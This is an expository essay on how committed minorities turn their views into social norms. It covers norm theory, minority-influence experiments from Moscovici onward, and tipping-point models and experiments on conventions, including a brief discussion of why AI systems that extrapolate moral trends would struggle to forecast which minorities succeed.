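# Committed minorities, tipping points and moral vanguards: how minority views become norms, and whether that can be foreseen

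## Norms, conventions and minorities

Every society has settled ways of doing things, from how strangers greet each other to who may marry whom, and many of them began as the practice or opinion of a few people. Psychologists, sociologists and philosophers study how a minority view becomes the general one. The mechanisms they have proposed include persuasion by a consistent minority, a critical mass of people who refuse to conform, and private doubts that suddenly become public. They also have to explain why most minority views remain minority views.

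Suppose two groups in the same country each make up five per cent of the population. Their members are equally committed, and in both groups they campaign, put up with ridicule and do not give in. In fifty years most of the country will agree with the first group, while the second will still stand at about five per cent. An observer today could not tell the groups apart by their size or commitment. Whether anything else could help her predict the outcome depends partly on what "becoming the norm" means, because the everyday word "norm" covers several things that can change separately.

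### Norms and conventions

In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Bicchieri (2014) defines a social norm as a pattern of behaviour that people prefer to follow on condition that they hold two beliefs about their group. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough others follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't. They need not like the rule. This condition separates social norms from moral ones, since the fact that nobody else pays is a passable excuse for not paying one's dues, but no one accepts such an excuse for murder.

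*The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, gives a formal definition. A rule is a social norm in a population, for a given type of situation, if a sufficiently large part of the population knows of the rule and would prefer to conform to it in that situation if they held the two expectations. These people are the conditional followers. The actual followers are those among them who do hold the expectations. The first group can be large while the second is small, so a norm can exist that hardly anyone follows. The chapter's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them in his debt. An onlooker would have seen no reciprocity among them, yet the norm of reciprocity explains why they worked in the dark. More importantly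 for minorities, the definition also implies that behaviour can change fast while everyone's preferences stay the same, because a change in what people expect of each other is enough.

A convention is simpler. The philosopher David Lewis analysed it in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes his account as arguably the received view. Lewis began with coordination problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention illustrates them with two people who want to dine together and do not mind whether they eat at Luigi's or at Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both pick the same restaurant and 0 if they pick different ones, so there are two equally good solutions and neither person can bring one about alone.

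Lewis defines a convention as a regularity R in people's behaviour in a recurring coordination problem that meets several conditions. Everyone conforms to R, everyone expects everyone else to, and all have roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes. Each person wants everyone to conform to R, provided that at most one person does not. Each would also have wanted everyone to follow a rival regularity R′, incompatible with R, if nearly everyone had been following R′ instead. All of this must be common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A convention is therefore a norm that solves a coordination problem and that people follow only because others do. It is arbitrary because any alternative would serve if everyone adopted it.

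Bicchieri requires only empirical expectations for a convention. A man who bows where everyone else shakes hands embarrasses himself but does the others almost no harm, so they have little reason to punish him. Social norms in her fuller sense apply where interests conflict. Her main example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. A norm of cooperation changes the payoffs. Cheating a cooperator now brings disapproval or worse, and mutual cooperation becomes the best outcome for each player. Mutual defection is also stable in the changed game. Bicchieri argues that every social norm, once it exists, creates a game of this kind. This is why norms, like conventions, can flip from one stable state to the other, though people who try to flip a norm face penalties that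 the man who bows does not.

The distinction between conventions and norms is not entirely sharp. Margaret Gilbert, one of Lewis's critics, objects that conventions carry an "ought" of their own (one should send a thank-you note, even in circles where few people still do), and Lewis himself thought that conventions tend to turn into norms. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, use the two words interchangeably, on the ground that the value of either practice depends mostly on how many people adopt it. That is reasonable for a mathematical model of spread, but it hides a difference that matters when judging minorities. A minority that rejects a norm of revenge or of child marriage can be right or wrong, which is not true of a minority that merely prefers one convention to another that would serve equally well.

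### Private attitudes, public behaviour and beliefs about others

*Modelling social norms* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez, 2024) distinguishes four quantities for each person: what she does (public behaviour), what she thinks is right (private attitude), what she believes others do, and what she believes others approve of. Smoking indoors is a good everyday example of how much these can differ.

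In *The prevalence of household second-hand smoke exposure and its correlated factors*, a survey of six Chinese counties, 84.4% of respondents supported a package of three tobacco controls that included a ban on smoking in public places. Yet 42.1% of the non-smokers said they would offer cigarettes to their guests, though 74.0% of the non-smokers who lived with a smoker in the family would ask that relative not to smoke in front of them. The Chinese heart patients interviewed in *Secondhand smoke exposure among patients with coronary heart disease* strongly disliked smoke. They too would speak up to a close relative, but they hesitated to say anything to guests, elders or acquaintances. One explained that offering a cigarette is a courtesy in the countryside. In *Addressing Parental Smoking in Pediatric Settings of Chinese Hospitals*, 27 of 33 parents said it was hard to ask others to stop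 smoking in front of their children in public, even under a smoke-free sign.

These studies did not measure expectations as Bicchieri does, so the claim that a social norm keeps these people quiet is an inference. Shyness would produce some of the same answers. But the patients themselves attribute their silence to custom ("It's our culture," said one), and a custom of hospitality would also explain why non-smokers even hand out the cigarettes.

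People can misjudge one another even when their attitudes and behaviour already agree. *The impact of a social norms approach on reducing levels of misperceptions* reports that only 1% of people smoked at the entrance of an English hospital, and that support for a smoke-free entrance was high. Respondents nevertheless thought that far more people smoked there, perhaps because smokers are conspicuous and their smoke lingers.

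A small model shows how these pieces combine in one person's choice. It comes from the economist George Akerlof, and Gavrilets and colleagues write it as follows:

u(x) = A₀π(x) − A₁(1 − x)y − A₂(1 − x)ȳ

Here x is 1 if she keeps the norm and 0 if she breaks it, y is 1 if she believes in the norm and 0 if she does not, and ȳ is the share of people who believe in it. The function π gives her material payoff, and the A's are weights. The middle term is the discomfort of acting against her own belief, and the last term is the reputation she loses by breaking the norm. Comparing u(1) with u(0), she keeps the norm when

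A₁y + A₂ȳ > A₀[π(0) − π(1)].

For an unbeliever, y is 0 and the first term drops out. She still conforms if there are enough believers that the loss of reputation would outweigh her gain from breaking the norm. In practice, she can only guess ȳ. If everyone guesses too high, the norm can survive with almost no believers left. Studies of preference falsification (publicly expressing a view other than one's own because of social pressure) examine this possibility in detail.

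In Norway the smoking norm itself changed. Nyborg and Rege (2003), in *On Social Norms*, explain the change with a model in which considerate smokers accept some inconvenience and earn non-smokers' approval, and non-smokers object more strongly the less used they are to other people's smoke. A law that clears the smoke from some places therefore makes non-smokers less tolerant everywhere, and smokers start to step outside even where no rule applies. In an earlier version, *The evolution of considerate smoking behavior*, they also derive that the new habit would outlast repeal of the law. Their evidence supports a shift in Norway after the 1988 amendments to its smoking law, but the claim about repeal is a result of the model. The model doesn't require smokers to change their opinion of smoking, only to notice that others now mind.

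### What it means for a minority to succeed

A committed minority consists of people who always act on the alternative, whatever others do. In Bicchieri's terms, their preference is unconditional. One of her examples is a devout man who wears a skullcap because of his compact with God and would wear it even if nobody else did. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (Andrighetto and Vriens, 2022) describes how such people can have disproportionate influence. By breaking a norm repeatedly and publicly, they change what everyone else expects to see, and a large enough group of them can tip the rest, as laboratory experiments on conventions have shown.

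"Committed" describes how people behave now, while two further terms describe what happens to their view later. A future-majority minority holds a view that most of the society will later share. A lasting fringe holds a view that remains a small minority's, whether or not it is right. Either may be committed, but a future-majority minority may also consist of people who keep their opinion to themselves. Nobody can tell in the present which of the two a group is, and this is the difficulty facing the observer of the two five-per-cent groups.

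Saying that a minority has succeeded can also mean that it changed people's minds, that it changed the norm, or only that it was right.

In the six Chinese counties, most people want an end to public smoking, but hosts still offer guests cigarettes. If the dislike of public smoking is newer there than the custom of offering cigarettes, this comes close to a case where opinions changed and the norm did not.

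A norm can change without anyone needing to form a new conviction. One example, from Ye and Zino, is the spelling of the Spanish word for "only". Writers used "solo" at the start of the nineteenth century, switched to "sólo" towards its end, and quickly returned to "solo" in the 2010s, possibly because the unaccented form is easier to type on an American keyboard. Either spelling is correct only because people agree to use it. Something similar can happen where moral convictions are at stake. According to Andrighetto and Vriens, early movers act on their own beliefs about what is right, but once a group has passed its tipping point, most of the others follow because their expectations have changed, and their personal beliefs may not change.

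Anyone who condemned footbinding in rural China around 1700 was right, even though their neighbours neither agreed with them nor gave up the custom. They would have been just as right if it had lasted to this day. The Manchu government began trying to abolish footbinding in 1665, but at the start of the twentieth century the vast majority of women in the northern rural counties had still undergone it. Families there abandoned it only from the 1910s on, over about thirty years.

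Many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* entry notes, so a practice is not morally better for having become the norm. Bicchieri considers how a community without honour killing might come to adopt it. The minority that changes the norm in such a case includes the person who first presents the killing as family devotion. He may offer his neighbours something compelling, and he benefits from being ahead of them.

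### Systems that extrapolate

The puzzle of the two minorities is a practical problem for an extrapolating system, meaning an AI system that estimates where a society's moral views are heading and uses the estimate to guide its conduct. Proposals for such systems go back to the early 2000s. They are appealing because a system that took its morals from the majority in northern rural China in 1900 would have helped to bind girls' feet until most families had stopped.

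A system that follows the present majority misses every reform in its early years, when most people still oppose it. Waiting for clear signs of movement would let it recognize a reform only slightly sooner. Ye and Zino point out that adoption of a new norm typically follows an S-shaped curve, in which the old norm persists for a long time and the new one then replaces it in a much shorter time. On the flat part of the curve, a minority whose view will become the norm can be the same size for decades as one that will remain a fringe. By the time their sizes differ, the change is well under way. Andrighetto and Vriens observe that people rarely anticipate social tipping and usually understand it only in hindsight.

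Following minorities instead requires a way to choose among them, because there are always many, they contradict one another, and some would make things worse. Choosing by zeal would favour whoever is loudest. To choose the minorities expected to win, the system would need a forecast it lacks. Even a correct forecast would cover only what people will come to think or do, so a successful promoter of honour killing would pass the test.

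The system's choice of evidence also matters. In the early 1970s, interviewers asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent an apartment to an unmarried couple, a case that *The Rules We Live By* takes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. All of them said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. A system that relied on their estimates of one another would have reported that landlords were evenly split, while one that relied on their answers about themselves would have found no opposition, although some may have told the interviewer what they thought he wanted to hear.

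## Minority influence in the laboratory

In the 1950s the American psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On their own they made almost no mistakes. When Asch secretly told everyone else in the room to name the same wrong line, the students went along about a third of the time. For years afterwards social psychologists mostly studied this kind of pressure from a majority. According to *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016), Serge Moscovici, a psychologist in Paris, wanted to know how a person or a school of thought without authority or credibility sometimes convinces other people. Theories of conformity could not explain this, because a minority cannot offer its numbers as evidence and has little power to punish disagreement.

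Moscovici thought that a minority gets its influence from consistency. If its members take a clear position, repeat it and refuse every compromise, other people cannot restore agreement by waiting for them to give in. He tested this by reversing Asch's experiment, so that the confederates were the minority.

### The blue slides

In 1969 Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux seated women students in groups of six, each made up of four ordinary participants and two confederates who were secretly working for the experimenters. All six first took a colour-vision test together, so that nobody could later blame a strange answer on bad eyesight. They then judged the colour and brightness of 36 slides. All the slides were blue, but they varied in brightness. According to the student revision page *moscovici et al 1969*, the confederates in 32 of the groups called all 36 slides green. In another 11 groups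 they said green 24 times and blue 12 times, in random order. The control groups had no confederates, and their members answered privately.

In the control groups, 0.25% of the answers were green. The inconsistent minority raised this to 1.25%, too small a difference to rule out chance. The consistent minority raised it to 8.42%, or about three of the average participant's 36 answers. Only 32% of participants ever said green, so those who did said it nine or ten times each on average. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives 18% for the consistent minority, but Butera and colleagues and the revision page both give 8.42%.

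The experimenters then told ten of the groups that another researcher wanted help with an unrelated study of vision. The participants sat behind cardboard screens and wrote down the colours of 16 disks that ranged from blue to green. Three disks at each end were clearly blue or green, and the ten in between were ambiguous. Participants who had sat with the consistent minority started to answer "green" nearer the blue end than the control group did. Those who had sat with the inconsistent minority showed no such shift. Oddly, the participants who had never said green in front of the others shifted more than those who had.

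Moscovici later admitted a weakness in this test. After hearing "green" dozens of times, people may have used the word more readily without seeing anything differently.

A recognizable position also mattered more than repetition alone. In 1974 Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki let participants name more than one colour for each slide. Some confederates always said green, while others said green for the bright slides and green-blue for the dim ones, or the reverse. The confederates who followed a pattern seemed more confident than those who always said green, and they led participants to answer green more often.

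To test whether these results were specific to minorities, Moscovici and Lage repeated the experiment in 1976 and added groups of four confederates and two participants. The table shows the results of both experiments.

| Experiment | Who called the slides green | Green answers by participants | Shift in the later private test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Nobody (control) | 0.25% | (baseline) |
| 1969 | Two of six, always | 8.42% | Yes |
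| 1969 | Two of six, two-thirds of the time | 1.25% | No |
| 1976 | Nobody (control) | 1.22% | (baseline) |
| 1976 | Two of six, always | 10.07% | Yes |
| 1976 | Two of six, inconsistently | 0.75% | No |
| 1976 | Four of six, always | 40.16% | No |
| 1976 | Four of six, inconsistently | 12.07% | No |

The consistent majority produced four times as many green answers as the consistent minority, and even an inconsistent majority produced slightly more than the consistent minority. But only the consistent minority changed where people drew the line between blue and green once they were alone.

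### Conversion theory

Moscovici built a theory on this contrast. He used "conversion" to mean a change of private judgment, which the person may not notice. *Studies in Social Influence* (Moscovici and Personnaz, 1980) describes how he thought it happens.

Suppose first that a woman disagrees with a majority. She assumes that so many people are probably right, or at least entitled to their view, and wonders why she doesn't see what they see. She thinks about the other people and how their answers differ from hers, and doesn't look carefully at the slide again. She may give their answer to end the disagreement. When she is alone, she returns to her old judgment, because what she said in the group had little to do with what she saw.

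A minority gets a worse reception from a participant than a majority does. At first she thinks its answer is a mistake. But its members repeat it and seem sure of themselves, and she cannot dismiss them as malicious or colour-blind. Eventually she wonders whether they have a point and checks their answer against the slide. She still won't agree with them aloud, since that would make her a deviant too. Later, in private, she judges the slide differently because she has spent the session trying to see what they saw.

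The theory therefore predicts that a minority will have more influence in private than in public, more after a delay, and more on related questions than on the one in dispute. Butera and colleagues report some support for the theory. In a 1985 experiment by Personnaz and Guillon, people discussed abortion with confederates who disagreed with them, then listened to a recording and said what they had been thinking at each point. Those who had faced a lone dissenter had thought more and more about the content of the argument, while those who had faced a majority had turned their attention to their relations with the others. In 2003 Tafani and colleagues exposed people to an unusual definition of drugs. A majority won more open agreement for it, but a minority did more to change people's core ideas about drugs, and its effect was still there ten days later.

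Moscovici and Personnaz pointed out that the theory does not explain how to get people to say what they have privately come to believe. Psychologists had studied how people come to believe what they have been made to say, but nobody knew how to bring about the reverse. Moscovici and Personnaz called this a moral and political problem as well as a scientific one, and did not try to solve it. This is a large gap in explaining how norms spread. A minority could in principle convert half a town without changing its customs, because people who keep their conversion to themselves do not change what others expect of them.

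### The afterimage experiments

Moscovici and Personnaz wanted to show that minorities change what people actually see, so they asked participants about afterimages, a measure on which they could not copy the confederate's answers. Someone who stares at a blue patch and then looks at a white screen sees yellow-orange, and after a green patch they see red-purple. If a minority had made a blue slide look greener, its afterimage should have moved towards red-purple. The 46 participants, students at the University of Paris, knew nothing about complementary colours.

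Each participant sat in a dark room with one confederate. Both privately wrote down the colour of the slide and rated its afterimage on a nine-point scale from yellow to purple. The experimenter then showed the participant figures, supposedly from earlier studies, for how many people had seen the slide as green: 81.8% in the majority condition and 18.2% in the minority condition. The confederate called the slide green aloud on 15 trials. Both then went back to answering in private, and the confederate later made an excuse and left the participant to finish alone.

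Hardly any participants said green. The afterimages shifted towards red-purple only in the minority condition, and most after the confederate had left. A second experiment with 28 participants gave the same result. The average rating rose from 5.1 (red) to 6.6 (between red-pink and pink) in the minority condition and fell from 5.1 to 4.7 in the majority condition. No participant in the first experiment admitted being influenced. Moscovici and Personnaz called their finding "more suggestive than it is firmly established."

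The same issue of the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* carried two attempts to repeat the afterimage experiment. Doms and Van Avermaet found that the afterimage shifted whether the confederate represented a minority or a majority. Sorrentino, King and Leo, who tested only minorities, found the shift only in participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Moscovici and Personnaz replied to Doms and Van Avermaet in a note added in proof. They said that the majority's effect had appeared only after the confederate left, and that a departure can change people's answers regardless of who has been influencing them. They added that even a complete refutation would not show conformity and innovation to be the same thing: "There are limits to what the laboratory can say against reality." This defence protects the theory from experimental refutation, but it also means that experiments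 cannot support the theory.

Robin Martin found a more likely explanation in the slide. Much of the light it transmitted was green, so people who looked at it more closely than before would have taken in more green. This would have moved their afterimage towards red-purple even if their colour perception had not changed. With a purely blue slide, closer attention should move the afterimage the other way. Martin ran this test in *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* (1995) and found the shift expected from closer attention, whether the deviant answers came from a majority or a minority and regardless of how suspicious participants were. A control group that heard no deviant answers showed no shift. In five further studies, published in 1998, both majorities and minorities again moved the afterimage, but more strongly among suspicious participants.

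The afterimage is therefore not evidence that minorities alter perception. One part of conversion theory is still fairly well supported, since hearing someone call a blue slide green apparently does make people look at the slide again. But they do so whether the person is in the majority or the minority.

### One process or two

If majorities and minorities both make people look harder, they may not need separate theories at all. Latané and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, proposed that the difference between their effects is "purely quantitative". In their account, the pressure that other people put on a person is a product of their strength (status, power or ability), their immediacy (closeness in space or time) and their number. Each additional person adds less than the one before:

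impact = s × Nᵗ, with t less than 1,

where N is the number of people, s is the impact of one person in the situation, and t sets how quickly the additions shrink.

Latané and Davis tested the formula by asking 1,008 people on the Ohio State University campus to sign "yes" or "no" under four questions about the local newspapers. Some sheets already had up to twelve signatures for one answer. The best-fitting curve was 24 × N^0.38, where N is the number of those signatures. On this curve, 24% of the people who would otherwise have disagreed go along with one signature (the observed figure was 20%), and about 62% go along with twelve.

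When a group is divided, someone who has not taken sides feels the difference between the two pressures. If t is 0.5, impact grows as the square root of the number of people. In a group where 90 people hold one view and ten hold another, all equally strong and close, the ten then exert a pressure of about 3.2 units and the 90 about 9.5. The minority is a ninth the size of the majority but exerts a third as much pressure, so each of its members has more influence than a member of the majority does. The undecided still lean towards the majority, because its total pressure is greater.

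Moscovici and his colleague Faucheux expected the size of a minority to matter little, and even thought that one dissenter might do better than several, because one person can be consistent more easily. Nemeth, Wachtler and Endicott tested this in 1977 by placing one, two, three or four confederates among six participants. Three had more influence than one or two, and four did about as well as three. This result fits Latané and Wolf's account better, although the participants answered aloud, so each one who gave in enlarged the minority for the rest. The exact shape of the curve is doubtful, because Butera and colleagues cite a 2005 analysis by Bond in which a straight line fitted most such data equally well.

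Latané and Wolf also acknowledged that their formula does not account for the issue or the arguments, and does not predict when an opinion that someone expresses in public will become their private one. Moscovici was interested in precisely this difference between public and private opinion.

The best evidence on that difference is a 1994 meta-analysis by Wood, Lundgren and colleagues, which statistically pooled the results of 97 laboratory experiments on minority influence. *Self definition defensive processing and influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) explains that "minority" in this research usually means people who are few in number and oppose the prevailing position, and who often by definition also lack special competence or status. According to Butera and colleagues' summary of the meta-analysis, minorities had more influence on private and indirect measures than on public ones.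 This fits what conversion theory predicts for minorities, but the theory's claim that majorities produce only outward compliance did not hold up.

This result does not require two mental processes. People who come to agree with an unpopular group have a reason to keep quiet that those who come to agree with a popular group lack. Embarrassment alone would then make minorities look more influential in private than in public. A 1984 experiment by Gabriel Mugny, using a version of Asch's line task, also suggests that the kind of influence depends on what people believe about the task. Under the usual instructions, the majority changed what participants said and the minority changed their private judgments. When Mugny first told participants that the lines involved optical illusions, the majority changed both and the minority changed neither. Because illusions explained why people might misjudge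 the lines, participants trusted the larger group and had no reason to wonder whether the dissenters had noticed something.

### Conditions beyond consistency

Consistency can also get a minority expelled. Wolf found in 1979 that consistent dissenters had less influence in close-knit groups, especially when the group could easily reject them. Mugny's solution was to distinguish two audiences within the majority, the people with power and the rest of the population. In this account, a minority must refuse to compromise with the powerful to be recognized as an alternative, but it does better to be flexible with everyone else.

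In experiments published in 1982, Mugny gave people texts from minority groups, including environmentalists, antimilitarists and xenophobes. The positions were the same in every version, but the slogans differed. A rigid group declared itself "absolutely" in favour of an extreme stand on every theme, while a flexible one was only "rather" in favour on some of them. Readers found the two equally consistent. The flexible group generally won more open agreement, but the two did about equally well on indirect measures. In a few other studies, a rigid group that came across as dogmatic drove people further from its position.

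A minority's influence also depends on who its members are. *The social psychology of minority influence* (Mugny and Pérez, 1991) describes a generation of studies that treated influence as identification. On this view, agreeing with a minority also means being like its members, and people may refuse for that reason alone. The American psychologist William Crano developed a related idea, the leniency contract. People hear out a minority from their own group without attacking it or arguing back very hard, on the unspoken condition that they need not change their minds on the point at issue. They do not extend this leniency to minorities from outside the group. But an argument heard this way can unsettle related beliefs, and if those change enough, the original belief may change later. In 1997 Alvaro and Crano gave students an argument against letting gay people serve in the armed forces and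 attributed it to a minority at the students' own university. The students' views on that question did not change, but their views on gun control did.

A minority also has less influence when it seems self-interested. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* lists seeming unbiased as part of an effective style, along with consistency, confidence and resistance to pressure. In the early 1980s Anne Maass and her colleagues compared single minorities, who differ from the majority only in opinion, with double minorities, who also belong to a different social group. Listeners tended to suspect double minorities of arguing out of self-interest and to give their views less weight.

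The people a practice harms often know the most about it, but they are also the most likely to look self-interested, so their audience may discount their views whether or not they are right. This is a problem for anyone who judges a moral cause by how people receive it.

### Useful dissenters

Charlan Nemeth, an American psychologist, was more interested in how dissenters affect other people's thinking than in whether they win. In her view, people who face a majority are under stress, assume that it is probably right and consider the problem only from its perspective. She thought dissent from a minority was less threatening and that, although people assume it is wrong, it leads them to consider the problem from more perspectives, including some that neither side had suggested. Moscovici had expected a minority to make people think about its own position, whereas Nemeth expected it to make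 them think about the whole issue.

In 1983 Nemeth and Wachtler showed groups of six people a simple figure and six complex ones, and asked which of the complex figures contained the simple one. Three did, one of them easy to spot and the other two hard. Each group included either a majority of four confederates or a minority of two, who picked the easy figure and one difficult one. In some groups their difficult choice was wrong. Participants copied the majority more. Those who faced a minority found more correct figures that nobody had named, without making more wrong guesses, whether or not the confederates were right. In other tasks, Nemeth found that people exposed to a dissenting minority recalled lists of words better and looked for information on every side of an issue.

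So a group can gain from a minority that is wrong and never persuades anyone. Nemeth's results are a reason to let dissenters speak, and they would apply equally to a minority that always stayed on the fringe.

### Connecting the dissenters

The confederates in all these experiments followed a script, whereas real dissenters hear the other side every day and can change their minds. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used no script in *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*, which examines what happens when ordinary people with an unusual opinion can see one another.

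The researchers divided 456 students at a university in north-eastern China into 16 online groups of about 28. The students answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 99, such as whether people buy Huawei products for their quality or out of patriotism. They then each saw the answers of five "neighbours", revised their own answers and chose which neighbours to keep. There were three rounds in all. In every group, an algorithm selected a minority of seven students whose first answers were close together and far from the rest. In half of the groups, these seven started with neighbours from across the network, while in the other half, three of each member's first five neighbours also belonged to the minority. None of the students knew about this arrangement.

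In every condition the minority drifted towards the majority, but it drifted less when its members could see each other. Majority members hardly moved towards a scattered minority and moved a little towards a clustered one. The effect of clustering on the majority was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the margin of error only just excluded zero. The experimenters also tried a "filter bubble", which showed everyone in the network mostly people who already agreed with them. Over the rounds this helped the minority hold together but reduced its influence on everyone else. The minority gained most from having allies in an otherwise open network.

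Clustering did not reverse the prevailing opinion in any of the groups. The seven made up about a quarter of each group, a share that has been enough to overturn a convention in experiments with fully committed minorities. These students had no commitment beyond a first answer and did not have to coordinate on a single view. There were also only three rounds of revision on three questions, which is little time to change a group's opinion.

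### Consistency as a sign of future success

The slide experiments are of limited use to the observer of the two five-per-cent groups. Moscovici's confederates drew green answers and private shifts from participants by calling blue slides green, so their consistency was no sign that they were right. The experiments compared consistent minorities with inconsistent ones over about an hour, and found that the inconsistent ones had almost no influence. They did not compare minorities that later prevailed with minorities that failed.

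The value of consistency as a predictor depends on how common it is among minorities that fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that one minority in twenty eventually wins, and that 90% of the winners and 80% of the losers are consistent. A consistent minority then has a 5.6% chance of winning, barely above the 5% base rate, while an inconsistent one has a chance of about 2.6%. A forecaster could reasonably lower their expectations of a group that wavered, but would have almost no reason to raise them for one that held firm. The real proportions are unknown, but consistency may be common among failures too, since sects and crank theorists often keep to their positions for decades.

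## Critical mass in conventions

People gain by following the same convention as others, whereas nobody in the slide experiments gained by matching the others' answers. Anyone who departs from the convention in use is worse off, so people have to watch what others do. A committed minority can therefore change a whole group's practice if it is large enough. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed people needed to do this.

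### The naming game

Researchers usually study critical mass with the naming game, in which randomly chosen pairs of players try to call the same object by the same name. No player sees the whole population, and none earns anything from general agreement. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) describes the version that physicists use, in which each player keeps a list of names. One player in each pair says a random name from her list. If the listener doesn't have that name, he adds it to his list, but if he does, the two have coordinated and both delete every other name. A population that starts with empty lists ends up with a single name.

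Now suppose that everyone has settled on the name B, except for a few committed players who always say A. In 2011 Jierui Xie and colleagues calculated that the committed players convert everyone else once they exceed about 10% of the population. Without committed players, the majority's name always wins in the two-name game, as Andrea Baronchelli explains in his primer *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017).

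Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014) showed in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game* that the threshold is sharp for a family of such games. As the population grows, the time to consensus increases only logarithmically if the minority is above the threshold, but exponentially if it is below. A minority just short of critical mass might therefore succeed by chance in a village, but in a large country this would take so long that it would practically never happen.

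In the physicists' version, a player who has heard A once is as likely to say A as B. The sociologist Damon Centola and his colleagues thought that people choose names more deliberately. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a learning model in which each person remembers the names that her last M partners used and says the most common one. She is trying to match her next partner, and her recent partners are the only evidence she has.

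### An example with twelve remembered partners

Let M be 12. A share C of the population is committed to the new name, and a share x of everyone else currently uses it. The chance that a random partner says the new name is then

r = C + (1 − C)x.

An uncommitted person's memory amounts to twelve draws, each with probability r of being the new name. She says the new name if it came up more than six times, and half the time if it came up exactly six times. The next value of x is therefore

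x′ = P(K > 6) + ½P(K = 6),

where K is the number of times the new name comes up in the twelve draws, which follows a binomial distribution. Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, proved that a large, well-mixed population can come to rest only where this calculation returns the value that went into it. Repeating the calculation treats everyone as replacing her whole memory at once, which distorts the timing but leaves the resting points where they are.

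At the start no uncommitted person uses the new name, so x is 0. The table follows x for two sizes of minority.

| Step | x when C = 20% | x when C = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 7.9% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 12% |
| 12 | 1.6% | 19% |
| 14 | 1.6% | 31% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 73% |
| 17 | 1.6% | 99% |

With 20% committed, few people ever meet the new name in most of their last twelve encounters. Those who do add a little to its use, but not enough to recruit many more, and the process stalls at 1.6%. With 25% committed, the process nearly stalls between the fourth and eighth steps, gaining only about one percentage point a step. An observer at that point would see a minority practice that was barely growing, but a few steps later almost everyone has switched.

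Many papers use "tipping point" and "critical mass" interchangeably, but the example shows why it is useful to separate them. If an outside event led about 25% of the uncommitted people to try the new name while the committed share was still 20%, use of the name would keep rising until it won. That state is the tipping point. As the committed share grows, the tipping point and the level at which the process would otherwise stall move closer together. They meet when the committed share reaches 24.2%, and the group then passes the tipping point without outside help. This committed share is the critical mass, and the simulations by Centola and colleagues give the same figure.

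The critical mass is well under half because people judge from small samples. Someone who knew the true shares would keep the old name until more than half of her possible partners had dropped it. But if she judges from only twelve encounters, she will occasionally meet mostly people who use the new name and switch early. Others then encounter her using the new name, which makes them more likely to switch too.

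### The experiment of 2018

To test the prediction, Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw one picture of a face throughout. In each round, the software paired players at random, and both partners typed a name for the face. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not. Players saw what their partner had typed, but did not know who the partner was or how many people were playing.

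Every group soon settled on a name. The researchers' confederates then all began to enter the same alternative, such as "Mary", and kept to it until the end. In most groups they had typed nothing before this. Anyone who joined them early would lose money, since most partners still used the old name.

The researchers compared five pairs of groups. In each pair, one group had a committed minority below 25% and the other had one of 25% or more. All five smaller minorities failed, the largest at 21%. In those groups, an average of 6% of the other players used the alternative in the final round, and people who tried it kept going back to the established convention. All five larger minorities, which ranged from 25% to 31%, won over most of the other players. Those between 25% and 27% won over 72% to 100%, and the one at 31% won over everyone. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had just one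 more member than the minority that failed.

Ten groups are not many, but all five of the larger minorities succeeded and all five of the smaller ones failed. If the size of the minority had made no difference, five successes would have fallen this way only once in 252 times. The experiment is good evidence that this system had a threshold between 21% and 25%, but weaker evidence for the learning model. The researchers made their prediction in advance, using a memory length estimated in an earlier experiment on the same website, and their model predicted 80% of the players' choices. But once a convention has formed, simply assuming that players will say what others have been saying would also predict most choices. And for trials as short as these, which averaged about 45 rounds, the model is compatible with a threshold anywhere from 20% to 30%.

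Centola and colleagues wrote that 25% is "not expected to be a universal value for changing social conventions". A different memory length would give a different figure. They also noted that their players had no attachment to any of the names, whereas people outside the laboratory often care about the established practice. When they added a bias towards the old convention to their model, they described the resulting increase in the size of the minority needed as marginal.

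That can only be true of a slight bias. If matching on the old name pays twice as much as matching on the new one, a player who remembers twelve partners switches only if more than eight of them used the new name. The same binomial calculation then gives a critical mass of about 43%. If matching on the new name pays twice as much instead, the critical mass is below 10%. People who break a social norm usually face disapproval as well as a mismatch, so an experiment with arbitrary names probably understates the critical mass needed to change a norm. Later experiments found that conflicting preferences or partisan labels can also keep an old practice in place.

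The confederates also arrived all at once and at full strength. A real movement with 5% of the population has to grow to 25%. In the learning model, it gets almost no help in doing so, because converts return to the old convention while the movement is below critical mass. Its growth to that point must therefore come from something other than the tipping of a convention.

### Why other models give other numbers

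Much of the disagreement between models comes from how many encounters it takes to change someone's behaviour. In the original naming game, one hearing is enough to make a player start using the new name half the time, and the critical mass is about 10%. In the learning model it depends on memory. Wyse and Foxall's formula, together with the simulations by Centola and colleagues, gives these values:

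| Partners remembered | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | none: any committed minority wins in time |
| 3 or 4 | 11% |
| 11 or 12 | 24% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 100 | about 40% |
| No limit | 50% |

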